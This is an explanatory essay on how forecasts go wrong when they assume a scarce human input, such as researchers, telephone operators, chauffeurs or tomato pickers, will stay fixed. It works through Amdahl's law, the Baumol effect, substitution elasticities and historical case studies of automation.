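# Forecasting errors from assuming a human bottleneck input stays fixed

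## How a scarce human input limits a forecast

Forecasts of how far a technology will spread often start from the people it needs, such as drivers, inspectors or researchers. The forecaster takes the number of people needed per unit of output today, estimates how many will be available, and concludes that growth must stop when the supply runs out. This calculation relies on a fixed-input assumption, which is that a process will keep needing a human input in the same proportion as today. The same reasoning appears in forecasts of an AI takeoff, a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI does the work of improving AI. In those forecasts, the scarce input is human researchers. The assumption sometimes holds for decades, but when it fails, the forecast can be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

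Suppose a laboratory that tests water samples employs ten technicians. Each sample takes one technician an hour, with 54 minutes spent preparing and measuring it and 6 minutes spent interpreting the reading and signing the result, so the laboratory finishes ten samples an hour. Then someone builds a machine that prepares and measures samples, and it becomes cheap enough for the laboratory to buy as many as it likes. Each technician now spends only 6 minutes on a sample, so the laboratory finishes 100 an hour. More machines would not increase that number, because the technicians have no time left to interpret and sign more results.

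Machines and technicians are complements here because the work needs both and each makes the other more valuable. The technicians' signing time is also the bottleneck, the input whose shortage sets the pace of the whole process. Not every complement is a bottleneck. The laboratory also needs sample bottles, but it has plenty, so the number of bottles is not a useful basis for forecasting its output.

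### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a formula for the laboratory's problem. Suppose a fraction p of a job runs s times faster and the rest runs at its old speed. Then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The denominator is the new running time as a fraction of the old one. The unchanged part still takes 1 − p, and the improved part takes p/s. In the laboratory, p is 0.9. If a technician waits while the machine runs, a machine 10 times as fast as a person makes the whole job 5.3 times as fast. A machine 100 times as fast makes it 9.2 times as fast, and one 1,000 times as fast makes it 9.9 times as fast. No machine can make the job more than 10 times as fast, because the other 6 minutes of work remain. This limit falls quickly as p gets smaller. Hill and Marty (2017), in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, give the example of a program that spends 75 percent of its time in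 one function. Even if that function became infinitely fast, the program would run at most four times as fast.

### The Baumol effect

The Baumol effect is to cost what Amdahl's law is to time. Suppose a technician's time costs $60 an hour, so that a sample costs $54 to measure and $6 to sign, and signing is a tenth of the total. If machines cut the cost of measuring tenfold, the sample costs $11.40 and signing is 53 percent of it. If they cut it a hundredfold, signing is 92 percent. The technicians' speed and wage stay the same throughout, so signing's share rises only because measuring gets cheaper.

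Scarce human inputs do become more expensive in practice. The economist William Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) explains why by dividing the economy into two sectors, one where output per hour of labour grows at a constant rate and one where it never grows. His example of the second is a half-hour horn quintet, which always takes two and a half hours of labour to perform. Because workers can move between the sectors, wages rise in both, and the slow sector has to pay the higher wage without producing more per hour. Its cost per unit of output therefore rises without limit relative to the fast sector's. If output per hour in the fast sector grows at 2 percent a year, the ratio doubles about every 35 years.

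Baumol then asked what happens if people consume the two outputs in fixed proportion. The slow sector absorbs more and more of the workforce, and the fast sector's share tends to zero. If the total number of workers stays the same, the growth rate of the whole economy also tends to zero. As in the laboratory, further progress in the fast part eventually adds almost nothing to total output.

### How easily one input replaces another

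Both results depend on an assumption about how far one input can substitute for another. Amdahl's law assumes no substitution, so every sample needs its 6 minutes. Real processes usually allow some. If measurement takes almost no time, for example, the laboratory might run each sample five times so that a technician could sign off the clear cases at a glance.

Economists use an elasticity to measure how easily one input can replace another. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define an elasticity in general as the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1 percent and the others are held fixed. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, applies this to the ratio of two inputs. If machine work becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to human work, the ratio of machine work to human work rises by σ percent. At σ = 0 the ratio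 never changes, as in Amdahl's law. Above 1, the cheaper input readily replaces the other. Between 0 and 1, the ratio rises by a smaller percentage than the relative price falls, so the cheaper input's share of total spending shrinks. The expensive input's share therefore grows, which is the Baumol effect.

Most evidence for the economy as a whole puts σ below 1. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) cite a survey of published estimates with a mean of 0.3 and two other recent papers with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. These figures measure substitution between capital and labour, which is easier than substitution between tasks, so Jones and Tonetti treat them as an upper bound and use 0.3. They also note that computers' share of income in the US private business sector fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent even as computing power grew enormously,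 as one would expect if σ is below 1.

Economists often call the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth speeds up a great deal only once the vast majority of them have been automated. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) repeats Jones's example that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is nowhere near that much more productive. Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy. By Jones and Tonetti's arithmetic, infinite productivity in everything software does would raise national output by only about 2 percent at σ = 0.5, and by less at 0.3.

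### The ceiling

A general formula covers all these cases. Call the human-only share the share of a process's tasks that only people can do at a given time, and let α be the rest, the automated share. The ceiling is the most the process can produce when its automated tasks cost nothing and only the human-only tasks limit it. With L people and σ between 0 and 1,

ceiling = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

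Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, proves this for AI research, but the algebra isn't specific to research. The proof uses a standard method of combining complementary tasks, which raises the work done on each task to the power (σ − 1)/σ, adds the results, and raises the sum to the power σ/(σ − 1). For σ below 1, the first power is negative, so a task with unlimited machine work contributes zero to the sum and no longer limits output. That leaves only the tasks that need humans. All L people now work on these, so each task gets L/(1 − α) of work instead of L. Substituting this amount into the sum gives the formula.

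At α = 0.9 and σ = 0, the ceiling is L/0.1, or ten times what the same people produced before any automation. This is the factor of 10 from Amdahl's law. At σ = 0.61, the central value in Tadepalli's calculations, the exponent rises from 1 to about 2.56 and the ceiling is about 370 times the starting output. Concentrating people on a tenth of the tasks multiplies output by 10, and abundant machine work, which partly makes up for scarce human work, multiplies it by a further 37. Jones and Tonetti get the same combined factor in a model of the whole economy when workers freed by automation move to the remaining tasks. Their 2 percent for software includes only the second effect, because it doesn't add freed workers to the rest of the economy.

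The ceiling is extremely sensitive to σ. If the automated share stays at 90 percent, the ceiling is about 27 times the starting output with Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, and about 760,000 times with 0.83, the top of Tadepalli's range. Two forecasters can therefore agree on exactly which tasks still need people and still disagree enormously about how much those tasks limit output.

A second ceiling can also keep output below the first. Tadepalli proves that output cannot exceed the number of people plus the machine labour, counted in person-equivalents. If the ten technicians have machines that do the work of fifty more, the laboratory cannot produce more than sixty technicians would, even where the first formula would allow 3,700. Raising the human ceiling then does not increase output until more machine labour is available.

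### Freezing the human-only share

So far α has stood still. Nothing in the formula requires that, and many forecasts go wrong by supplying the requirement themselves.

Suppose two forecasters study the laboratory in the year when machines do 90 percent of the work. They agree on every current fact, and both assume σ is 0. One assumes that the human-only share will stay at 10 percent. The other expects it to halve every year as machines learn to interpret routine readings and then harder ones. The table gives each forecaster's ceiling as a multiple of output before automation.

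| Year | Human-only share, frozen | Ceiling | Human-only share, halving | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 5% | 20 |
| 2 | 10% | 10 | 2.5% | 40 |
| 3 | 10% | 10 | 1.25% | 80 |
| 4 | 10% | 10 | 0.63% | 160 |
| 5 | 10% | 10 | 0.31% | 320 |

After five years the forecasts differ by a factor of 32, even in the strictest case, where no substitution is possible. At σ = 0.61, each halving would multiply the ceiling by almost six instead of two. The two forecasters fit the year 0 data equally well and disagree only about a rate of change, so measuring today's laboratory more carefully will not settle which of them is right.

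A forecast that assumes a fixed human share is right if the share does stay fixed. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that seem likely to stay with people for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. A falling share raises the ceiling only until it stops falling, so if such tasks permanently make up 5 percent of a process, the ceiling at σ = 0 stays at 20, and growth eventually slows to the pace at which people get better at the work.

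Amdahl's law began as a forecast that treated the share of work a computer must do one step at a time as fixed. Amdahl (1967) argued against building computers out of many processors working in parallel. Data "housekeeping", which had to be done sequentially, took up 40 percent of the instructions in ordinary use, and that share had barely changed in about ten years. Amdahl thought special-purpose machines might halve the share, but that cutting it to a third of its level was highly improbable. On those figures, many processors could be at most five to seven times as fast as one.

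Twenty-one years later, *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on three physics programs, using a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. Gustafson put the step-by-step share of these programs at 0.4 to 0.8 percent, for which Amdahl's formula would allow a speedup of only about 110 to 200. The formula is correct, but Gustafson counted differently, because people with a thousand processors use them to run a much bigger problem in the same time, with a finer grid or more time steps, rather than to finish the old problem sooner. The step-by-step part hardly grows with the problem, so its share, which Amdahl had taken as a property of computing, depends on what people choose to compute.

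Amdahl partly anticipated this. In the same paper, he concedes that engineers had cleared each earlier obstacle in turn, and that it is always hard to foresee how they will clear the next: "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks." Forecasters who cannot imagine a way around a present-day bottleneck should therefore be less confident that it will last.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They then recalculate growth over the period with the automated share held at its 1950 level, while letting machines improve on those tasks as fast as they did. Productivity growth (output growth beyond what extra labour and capital explain) falls by 87 percent. Most of the gain came from putting machines on new tasks, because improving machines on a fixed set of tasks soon adds little when the tasks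 people still do limit output.

The direction of the finding is more reliable than the 87 percent figure, which is rough. The figure falls to 57 percent at σ = 0.1, and the automated shares come from ChatGPT's Deep Research, which labeled lists of tasks decade by decade. If the true rate of automation was half the rate implied by those labels, the yearly gap between machine and human improvement, which drives the result, could be as small as 0.1 percentage points instead of at least 3.6.

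Those shares imply that the human part of the work halved about every 40 years, so the second forecaster's one-year halving is much faster than in the economy as a whole, though slower than Tadepalli's central estimates imply for AI research. The slow tasks become more expensive while their number shrinks, and which effect is larger in the end depends on the pace of automation. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve with the data they gather. When tasks are complements in this model, the automated share rises steadily towards 100 percent and outweighs the Baumol effect.

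### Scarce now, scarce later, still necessary

Forecasts based on a human bottleneck usually conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that the people are scarce now, that they will stay scarce, and that the process will continue to require them.

The claim that workers are scarce today is often true and easy to check from high wages, unfilled posts and waiting customers. Whether the shortage will last depends on how long training takes, how many people enter the trade and whether higher pay attracts more of them. A forecaster can predict the supply of workers correctly and still be wrong about how much it will limit output. Trained technicians may be as rare in twenty years as they are today, but their scarcity will not hold back a laboratory that no longer needs them to sign off on its results.

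Wage and vacancy figures cannot show whether the process will keep needing scarce workers. A shortage makes these workers expensive, and employers most want to do without expensive labour. Jones and Tonetti assume in their model that automation goes first, on average, to tasks with high labour costs. They have not measured this, but if it is even roughly right, strong evidence of a shortage today is a reason to doubt that the need for these workers will stay fixed.

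A machine can end the need for the human input by taking over the task unchanged, as robots did with spot-welding and spray-painting in car plants. In the formula, α rises and L stays the same.

A human bottleneck can also end, or shrink to almost nothing, because someone redesigns the process surrounding the human task. Baumol's horn quintet still takes two and a half hours of labour, and no machine plays the horn parts. But Baumol noted that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance with far higher productivity. One performance can reach a million listeners, which brings the labour per listener close to zero. A forecaster who asked only whether a machine could play the horn would have missed this fall in labour per listener.

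Users can also take over the work. Baumol listed self-service among the changes that had raised productivity in shops, though he still classed retailing as a trade in which productivity could not keep rising. He also expected amateurs to take over more of the crafts and the performing arts as professionals became too expensive. In the laboratory's case, a household would dip a test strip in the water and compare the colour with a chart. A study of what machines can do would not reveal this change, because people still do the task. But they do it unpaid, and each new customer adds to the supply of labour.

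## Telephone operators and chauffeurs

The best-known forecast based on a human bottleneck concerns the telephone. Early callers could not dial. They told an operator, nearly always a young woman, whom they wanted to reach, and she connected the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. According to a popular story, someone at the Bell System, the AT&T companies that ran most American telephones, calculated that every woman in the country would soon have to work as an operator. Automatic switching then made the calculation worthless. The story fits the fixed-input assumption so neatly that its origin is worth checking.

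### The source of the operator forecast

The oldest version of the telephone operator forecast that is easy to find is in *Innovation and Entrepreneurship*, by the management writer Peter Drucker (1985). Drucker wrote that "in 1909 or thereabouts" a Bell statistician projected the US population and the number of operators needed to handle the growing volume of calls. The projections implied that every American woman between 17 and 60 would have to work at a switchboard by 1925 or 1930. Drucker does not name the statistician or cite a document. He also wrongly says that Bell engineers put the first automatic switchboard into service two years later. Another company had opened one in 1892, and Bell opened its own first dial office in 1919. No record of the projection from the time has come to light, so it is best treated as an anecdote.

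A forecast of this kind would probably have been wrong about telephones as well as operators. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reproduces census figures of 2.4 million US telephones in 1902 and 6.1 million in 1907, a growth rate of 21 percent a year. At that rate there would have been about 270 million by 1927, or more than two for every American, but there were only 18.5 million.

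AT&T's archives contain a milder version of the forecast. In an internal memo of May 1930, W. M. Orbach wrote that if the company kept growing at its current rate, "in a few years we will need most of" a group that Feigenbaum and Gross identify as the young women in American cities. By then Bell had been installing dial telephones for more than ten years, and they made up almost a third of its telephones, so the memo cannot have prompted the switch to dial.

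AT&T's *Evolution of the Switchboard* (1965), a talk for the company's board of directors, makes a similar calculation in hindsight. Bell had 115,000 operators in 1919. With the same number per 10,000 telephones and every call still connected by hand, it would have needed about a million by 1965. According to the talk, this could never have happened because the public would not have paid the prices needed to cover the wages. A shortage of operators would have made service expensive and kept the network small long before the company ran out of women to hire.

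### Why large cities ran short of operators

The concern about operators was real and predated Orbach's memo. In 1917, AT&T's engineers began advising the Bell companies to install mechanical switching in large cities, which they expected to cut the number of operators needed by 70 to 80 percent. The company's 1937 internal history lists the complexity of manual service, the limited supply of operators and their rising wages as pressures in those years.

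The complexity came from the number of possible connections. Ten telephones form 45 pairs, and N telephones form N(N − 1)/2, so a city with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion. Operators' work grew more slowly than the number of pairs because they handled only the calls people made, but each call took more work in a large city. An exchange, the building where subscribers' lines met, typically served up to 10,000 subscribers. In a small town, one operator could connect both ends of a call. In a city with ten equal-sized exchanges and calls spread evenly among them, nine calls in ten needed a second operator at another exchange, and some calls also needed a third in between. Operators in large cities had more exchange names to learn and more of the board to reach, so doubling the subscribers more than doubled the number of operators, and the job required better ones.

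As a simplification, Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of manual switching rises with the square of the number of subscribers. National figures don't show such a steep rise. Telephone companies' employment fell from 15.5 people per million calls in 1902 to 12.0 in 1917, when operators still connected nearly all calls. The problem was in the big cities, so it doesn't show up in the national average.

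Historians differ on how much wages mattered. Price (2019), in *Goodbye, Operator*, says that wage rises during and after the First World War were probably the main reason Bell changed its mind, and compares them with those that later led American farmers to replace horses with tractors. Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where more young women had jobs did not adopt dial any earlier. This is evidence against local labour shortages as the trigger, but it cannot rule out Price's explanation, because a comparison between cities would not detect a nationwide rise in wages. They also found that operators' share of young women's jobs was growing rapidly before cities converted, which suggests that AT&T's own hiring was using up the supply of young women workers.

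The company also limited its own supply of operators. It did not employ women with "foreign" accents and considered most women under five feet tall too short for the switchboard, according to *Telephone Operators*, an article on the engineering history site ETHW. Relaxing these rules would have brought in more applicants, but Feigenbaum and Gross think AT&T would still have faced the same problem.

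### How the dial replaced the operator

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the first mechanical switching system in 1889. According to industry lore, the local operator was married to a rival undertaker and was sending Strowger's customers to her husband. In the later form of the system, each telephone had a rotary dial. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that moved a series of selectors at the exchange, completing a circuit to the right telephone without an operator.

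Automated switching split the operator's job between the machine, which made the connection, and the caller, who had to find the number and enter it correctly. Milton Mueller, a communications scholar whom Price interviewed, says "the customer was actually doing work". Every call came with a caller to dial it, so this labour could not run short. Bell's managers still saw the extra work for customers as a drawback, because they were selling a personal service in which operators took messages, made wake-up calls and summoned doctors. When Bell did convert, it had to use newspapers, radio, film previews and demonstrations to teach the public to dial, and some customers resented having to do it.

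In large cities, the dial also required a new way of writing telephone numbers. Callers there had always asked for an exchange by name and then a four-digit number, but they could not enter a name on a dial with only digits. AT&T put letters next to the digits so that callers could dial a three-character prefix for the exchange. Feigenbaum and Gross think that dial service might not have been possible without this change.

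### Why Bell took until 1978

The first automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, on 3 November 1892. It had 75 subscribers and room for 99, according to America Comes Alive's *The Telephone Operator*. Bell's original patents expired in 1894, and thousands of independent telephone companies entered the market. Some bought Strowger's machines, especially for rural exchanges where it was hard to keep an operator on duty around the clock. According to Price, about 300,000 of more than 11 million subscribers had automatic service in 1910. The 11 million figure looks too high, because the Census Bureau counted only 8.7 million telephones in 1912, but the automatic share was below 5 percent using either total.

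Bell's pilot tests of automatic switching in the early 1900s found no real savings and no better service. The machines did not match the speed and accuracy of human operators until the late 1910s. Bell opened its first dial office in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. (Price gives December 1921 for the first fully automated office, but AT&T's account gives the earlier date.) Dial telephones made up 32 percent of Bell's total by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed in June 1978.

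Some customers wanted dial service before Bell did. According to Telephone Collectors, a site for enthusiasts, subscribers of independent telephone companies fought to keep their dials when Bell bought those companies. Los Angeles and some other cities approved such purchases only if the dial service continued.

Feigenbaum and Gross give two main reasons for the delay. The first is that call switching was connected to almost everything else AT&T did. Operators timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who had trouble getting through. The company had designed its telephones, directories and number system around them, and regulators had approved prices based on the cost of their labour. Preparing a single exchange for dial service usually took two to three years.

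Their model shows how such connections can make a useful machine unprofitable. A firm has several activities, such as billing and directory service. Each one combines a task of its own with a task that all of them share, which here is switching. Automating either task saves an amount r, and the firm saves a further amount m if both tasks use the same technology, whether manual or automatic. The cost of one activity, before the price of the machines, is then

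cost = 1 − r × (number of its two tasks automated) − m (if the two tasks match)

If r = 0.2 and m = 0.3, the activity costs 0.7 when everything is manual. Automating switching alone raises the cost to 0.8, because the machine saves 0.2 but the mismatch adds 0.3. Automating both tasks lowers the cost to 0.3. Whenever m is larger than r, automating switching alone loses money even if the machine is free. The firm then has to convert the whole system or wait, and converting pays only if the savings cover the cost of many more machines.

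The second reason is that the savings depended heavily on market size. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 79 percent of cities ranked 51 to 100, 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent of the rest. More than 40 percent of Americans still lived in rural areas, so Bell had many small exchanges where a machine would save little.

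AT&T was also a regulated monopoly and may have had little reason to hurry because it had few competitors, but Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that this explains the delay. Regulators limited AT&T's return on capital, so it had a reason to buy expensive equipment and use the cost to justify higher prices. They also point out that automation took from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. But the state ran the telephones in both countries, so these cases don't show how fast a competitive industry would have automated. In the United States, the companies that had to compete with Bell were the first to adopt the machines.

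### What happened to the operators

The number of operators kept rising for decades after Bell began to automate. Price gives about 178,000 in 1920 and 342,000 at mid-century. In Time's *Automation*, the steel executive Benjamin Fairless cites the increase of 159,000 operators, or 79 percent, between 1940 and 1950 as proof that fears of automation were "just plain silly".

The increase happened because dial service at first replaced operators only on local calls, while the network and its long-distance traffic kept growing. Before the dial, a typical long-distance call took seven or more operators and about ten minutes to connect. Local dialling and other changes cut this to three operators, and in the 1940s equipment that let operators dial distant numbers cut it to one. In the 1950s callers began dialling long-distance calls themselves, and by 1965 about half of these calls needed no operator.

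Conversion had a sudden effect on jobs. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used an AT&T list and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to date the first conversion in 688 cities, then matched the dates to census records from 1910 to 1940. They focused on 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had converted by 1940. Cities of this size usually switched all their subscribers at once, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the dial from slower changes. After a conversion, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent compared with the trend in similar cities that had not converted. The remaining operators handled long-distance, information and emergency calls, and tended to be older and more experienced.

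Women who were already operators when their city converted to dial service were less likely to be working ten years later than similar women in the same neighbourhoods or operators in cities without dial service. Those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Feigenbaum and Gross followed the women through marriages and name changes using family trees on the genealogy site FamilySearch. They could trace only about one operator in six to the next census, and weighted the results to make the sample more representative.

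Younger women who entered the labour market after a conversion were as likely to have a job as those who entered before it. More of them became typists and secretaries, and others took lower-paid work such as serving food. Much of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The women whose numbers had seemed to limit the telephone network were now available to other employers. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire, though this happened less in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

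By 1960 the number of operators had fallen below 250,000, and some observers expected it to settle there. The economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker, quoted by Conversable Economist, wrote in 1964 that no machine in the foreseeable future would completely handle calls such as person-to-person, credit-card or coin-box long-distance calls. She quoted an AT&T executive who expected to need "about the same number of operators we need now, perhaps more".

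Baker was trying to reassure workers rather than warn of a shortage, but he also assumed a fixed human input, this time for the calls that machines did not yet handle. A new console that the company had used since 1963 already weakened that assumption. It cut an operator's time by about 25 percent on person-to-person calls and about 50 percent on coin calls. By 1984 about 40,000 operators were left, and by 2019 the telecommunications industry employed 1,460.

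### The chauffeur forecast

A similar forecast about cars is attributed to Gottlieb Daimler, one of the first car makers. Stuttgart Tourist, the tourism site for the city where he worked, quotes him as saying that worldwide demand for motor vehicles would not exceed one million, "if only for lack of available chauffeurs". The site gives no date or source, so the quotation may not be genuine. The world now has over a billion motor vehicles, more than a thousand times the predicted limit.

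The chauffeur forecast failed for a different reason from the operator forecast. Telephone calls stopped needing an operator, but for more than a century no machine could drive a car, and nearly every car still needs a driver. The mistake was to assume that the driver had to be a paid chauffeur. Owners and their families learned to drive, so most new cars came with someone to drive them.

Car owners could take over from chauffeurs because ordinary people could learn to drive and were willing to do it without pay. Telephone callers could take over part of the operator's job only after engineers had reduced that part to turning a dial. A machine had to do the rest, because callers could not reach into a switchboard miles away.

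### How long the operator limit lasted

Even after the automatic exchange opened in La Porte in 1892, a forecast that operators would connect Bell's calls for the next twenty years would have been correct. Extended to fifty years, it would have been wrong for more than half of Bell's telephones. The number of US telephones rose almost fivefold between 1902 and 1917, while operators still connected nearly all calls. The shortage of operators didn't stop this growth, but it made it more expensive and worsened service in large cities.

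The date of the invention would have been a poor guide to when the limit would end, because 27 years passed between La Porte and Norfolk. The tests of the late 1910s, in which machines first matched operators on speed and accuracy, were a much better guide. Most of Bell's telephones had dials about twenty years later.

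## Tomato pickers in California after 1964

Bell's shortage of operators built up over decades, so its effects are hard to separate from those of other changes. California's tomato growers, by contrast, lost most of their pickers on 31 December 1964, when the US government ended the bracero programme. The programme had brought seasonal labourers from Mexico to American farms. Growers of many other crops lost workers on the same day, but only some could buy machines to replace them.

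### The bracero programme and its end

The bracero programme began in 1942 as a wartime measure. It grew to supply almost half a million workers a year, usually on contracts of six weeks to six months, according to Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, says growers planted more crops that needed cheap hand labour because braceros were available. More braceros worked in canning tomatoes than in any other California crop. At the peak of the 1964 harvest, 37,870 braceros made up 89 percent of the tomato workforce, according to figures collected by Runsten and LeVeen (1981), in *Mechanization and Mexican Labor in California Agriculture*.

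Officials wanted to end the bracero programme to help American farm workers. President Kennedy said it clearly harmed their wages and employment, and in 1962 his administration raised the wage that farmers had to pay braceros, making them less attractive to hire. A sociologist told Congress that extending the programme amounted to repealing the law of supply and demand. Farmers were still surprised when it ended, according to the Center for Immigration Studies (2024), a think tank that favours lower immigration.

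Runsten and LeVeen report that many in the tomato industry expected canning tomatoes to move to Mexico if wages rose far enough to attract Americans. Del Monte and other food companies had recently set up operations there. Runsten and LeVeen were writing 16 years later and do not quote anyone who made the prediction at the time. In a written forecast from 1963, the University of California said that large strawberry growers "would probably cease to produce strawberries" and that a much smaller industry of family and tenant farms would take their place.

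The officials and the growers were on opposite sides, but both based their predictions on the assumption that a ton of tomatoes always needs the same amount of picking. If so, the loss of most of the pickers must either raise wages until Americans take the jobs or drive the crop out of the state. A few economists disagreed. In 1965, Lamar Jones and James Christian predicted that more mechanisation would offset almost all of any rise in wages.

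### The harvester and its tomato

Hand pickers went through a tomato field three to six times as the fruit ripened, filling boxes that held about 50 pounds. A machine could go through only once, so the whole crop had to be ripe on the same day and tough enough to survive the handling. Ordinary tomatoes ripened unevenly and bruised too easily. Jack Hanna, a plant breeder at the University of California, began working on the problem in the 1940s. According to Miyao and Hartsough (2010), Hanna selected vines that set their fruit at about the same time and bore tomatoes that resisted bruising. In 1949, the university's engineers joined the effort and started designing a harvester.

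The work went slowly while braceros were plentiful. The growers' association gave Hanna small grants, such as $1,000 in 1956. In 1959, debates in Congress suggested that the bracero programme might not survive, and the association paid for what it called a crash programme. The engineers had a prototype in the field that year. By 1961 the Blackwelder company was selling a harvester and recommending a tomato variety to go with it, according to *Contradictory Impacts*, an article from The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan. Early machines roughly doubled how much each worker could harvest, but in 1964 they still picked only 3.5 percent of the crop.

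Growers were slow to adopt the tomato harvester partly because they could still hire braceros. Canners also bought nearly all the tomatoes under contracts that specified the seed and the quality. To accept machine-picked fruit, canners had to handle it in bulk containers, wash and sort it more, and run their plants at different hours. As with automatic switching, the machine was of little use until the businesses around it changed. The end of the bracero programme gave canners a reason to change, and some bought harvesters and leased them to growers.

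The table uses figures from Runsten and LeVeen. A worker-week is one person's work for a week of the harvest.

| Year | Canning tomatoes (million tons) | Picked by machine | Worker-weeks per 1,000 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 2.32 | 0.5% | 158 |
| 1962 | 3.23 | 1.3% | 125 |
| 1963 | 2.46 | 1.3% | 125 |
| 1964 | 3.00 | 3.5% | 126 |
| 1965 | 2.47 | 20% | 108 |
| 1966 | 3.14 | 70% | 92 |
| 1967 | 3.19 | 80% | 78 |
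| 1968 | 4.90 | 92% | 60 |
| 1969 | 3.37 | 98% | 54 |
| 1970 | 3.36 | 100% | 46 |

Tomato production fell by 18 percent in 1965, even though the government let in some Mexican contract workers for that harvest as a transitional measure. In 1966 production was above its 1964 level. The 1968 crop was 63 percent larger than the 1964 crop, but harvesting it took 292,500 worker-weeks, compared with the roughly 618,000 it would have taken at the 1964 rate. Growers went from harvesting almost none of the crop by machine to almost all of it in five years, far less time than Bell took to switch to dial telephones.

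Runsten and LeVeen say that the tomatoes of the late 1960s were still too soft and ripened too unevenly for machine harvesting, and that growers lost a good deal of fruit until after 1970. Mechanical harvesting still saved growers $5.41 to $7.47 a ton after accounting for the cost of the machine, when tomatoes sold for roughly $25 to $39 a ton. The savings went mostly to larger farms. A harvester could cover about 100 acres in a season, and in 1964 about 65 percent of growers had fewer than 100 acres of tomatoes.

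The industry needed fewer workers for the harvest, but it still needed people to stand at a moving belt and sort the fruit. About 80 percent of this new workforce were women, and they earned 15 to 25 cents an hour less than the pickers had.

### What happened to wages

Clemens and colleagues tested the officials' prediction by comparing states. No one had published a full count of braceros by state, so they assembled one from government archives. They sorted the states into three groups by the share of braceros in seasonal farm labour in 1955. In six states (Arkansas, Arizona, California, New Mexico, South Dakota and Texas) the share was above 20 percent. The second group had a smaller share, and the third had no braceros. If losing braceros raised wages, wages should have risen faster after 1964 in the states that had lost the most.

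They calculated that in a state where braceros made up 30 percent of farm labour, losing the braceros would raise wages by about 12 percent if farmers kept the same equipment, methods and crops, and by about 3 percent if farmers could also buy more equipment of the kind they already used. The data rule out both predictions. Farm wages in the six states followed about the same path as in the states with few braceros, and in both groups they rose more slowly than in the states with none. The number of Americans in seasonal farm work did not rise faster in the six states either.

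Their explanation depends on having two ways to grow the same crop. Suppose 100 acres need one worker per acre when picked by hand and one per four acres when picked by machine. With 85 workers, farmers can pick 80 acres by hand and 20 by machine. If 45 workers leave, the remaining 40 can still harvest everything, with 20 acres picked by hand and 80 by machine. Each method uses as many workers per acre as before, so an extra worker is worth the same to a farmer and the wage does not change. The wage starts to rise only when fewer than 25 workers are left, because by then every acre is already picked by machine.

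The wage result is an average over all the crops in a state. But tomato harvest workers' wages rose 26 percent in 1965 by Runsten and LeVeen's index, while farm wages nationwide rose about 4 percent.

The result would also mean less if other Mexican workers had replaced the braceros. Clemens and colleagues think this did not happen on a large scale in the first years. According to records, more than 99.5 percent of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 went home, and arrests at the border did not rise much. But Runsten and LeVeen describe growers helping former braceros get green cards, which let them live and work in the United States permanently. They cite an estimate by Senator George Murphy that California had 35,000 more green-card workers in 1965 than in 1964. A senator's estimate is weak evidence, but if it is even roughly right, these workers replaced some of the braceros and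 helped keep wages down.

### Crops with and without a machine

The differences between crops are better evidence that the machine mattered. Clemens and colleagues tested whether production of nine of the main bracero crops fell further after 1964 in the states that had relied more on braceros. The relative decline was modest and short for tomatoes and cotton, which had harvesters, and larger and longer for sugar beets, which farmers could only partly mechanise. Five of the six crops with no comparable machine had large and lasting declines. Harvester use also jumped in California's tomato fields but not in Ohio's, where growers had not depended on braceros.

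A smaller harvest was only one possible outcome for a crop that had no harvesting machine. Runsten and LeVeen's figures for California show that individual crops developed very differently over the following decade. A crop could expand in California over this period even if it had fallen behind other states in the years just after 1964.

| Crop | Harvest machine in 1964 | Change in output, 1963–76 | Change in hours of hand labour, 1963–76 |
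|---|---|---|---|
| Canning tomatoes | On sale | +153% | −46% |
| Fresh-market tomatoes | None gentle enough | +12% | −12% |
| Lettuce | Test model | +59% | −30% |
| Lemons | None gentle enough | +41% | −39% |
| Strawberries | None | +84% | +80% |
| Asparagus | Prototypes | −49% | −84% |

The closest comparison is between canning and fresh-market tomatoes. Hours of hand labour per ton fell by about 79 percent for canning tomatoes and about 21 percent for fresh-market tomatoes, which the harvester damaged.

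Lettuce and lemon growers reorganised the work. They hired fewer people, often former braceros with green cards, kept them for longer and paid them by the amount they picked. One association of lemon growers cut its number of pickers from 6,611 in 1966 to 3,335 in 1972 while picking almost as many boxes. Most of this drop came from employing each picker for longer. The average picker worked 55 days a year instead of 31, and total hours fell by only 13 percent. A forecaster who counted pickers would therefore have found a much larger saving in labour than one who counted hours.

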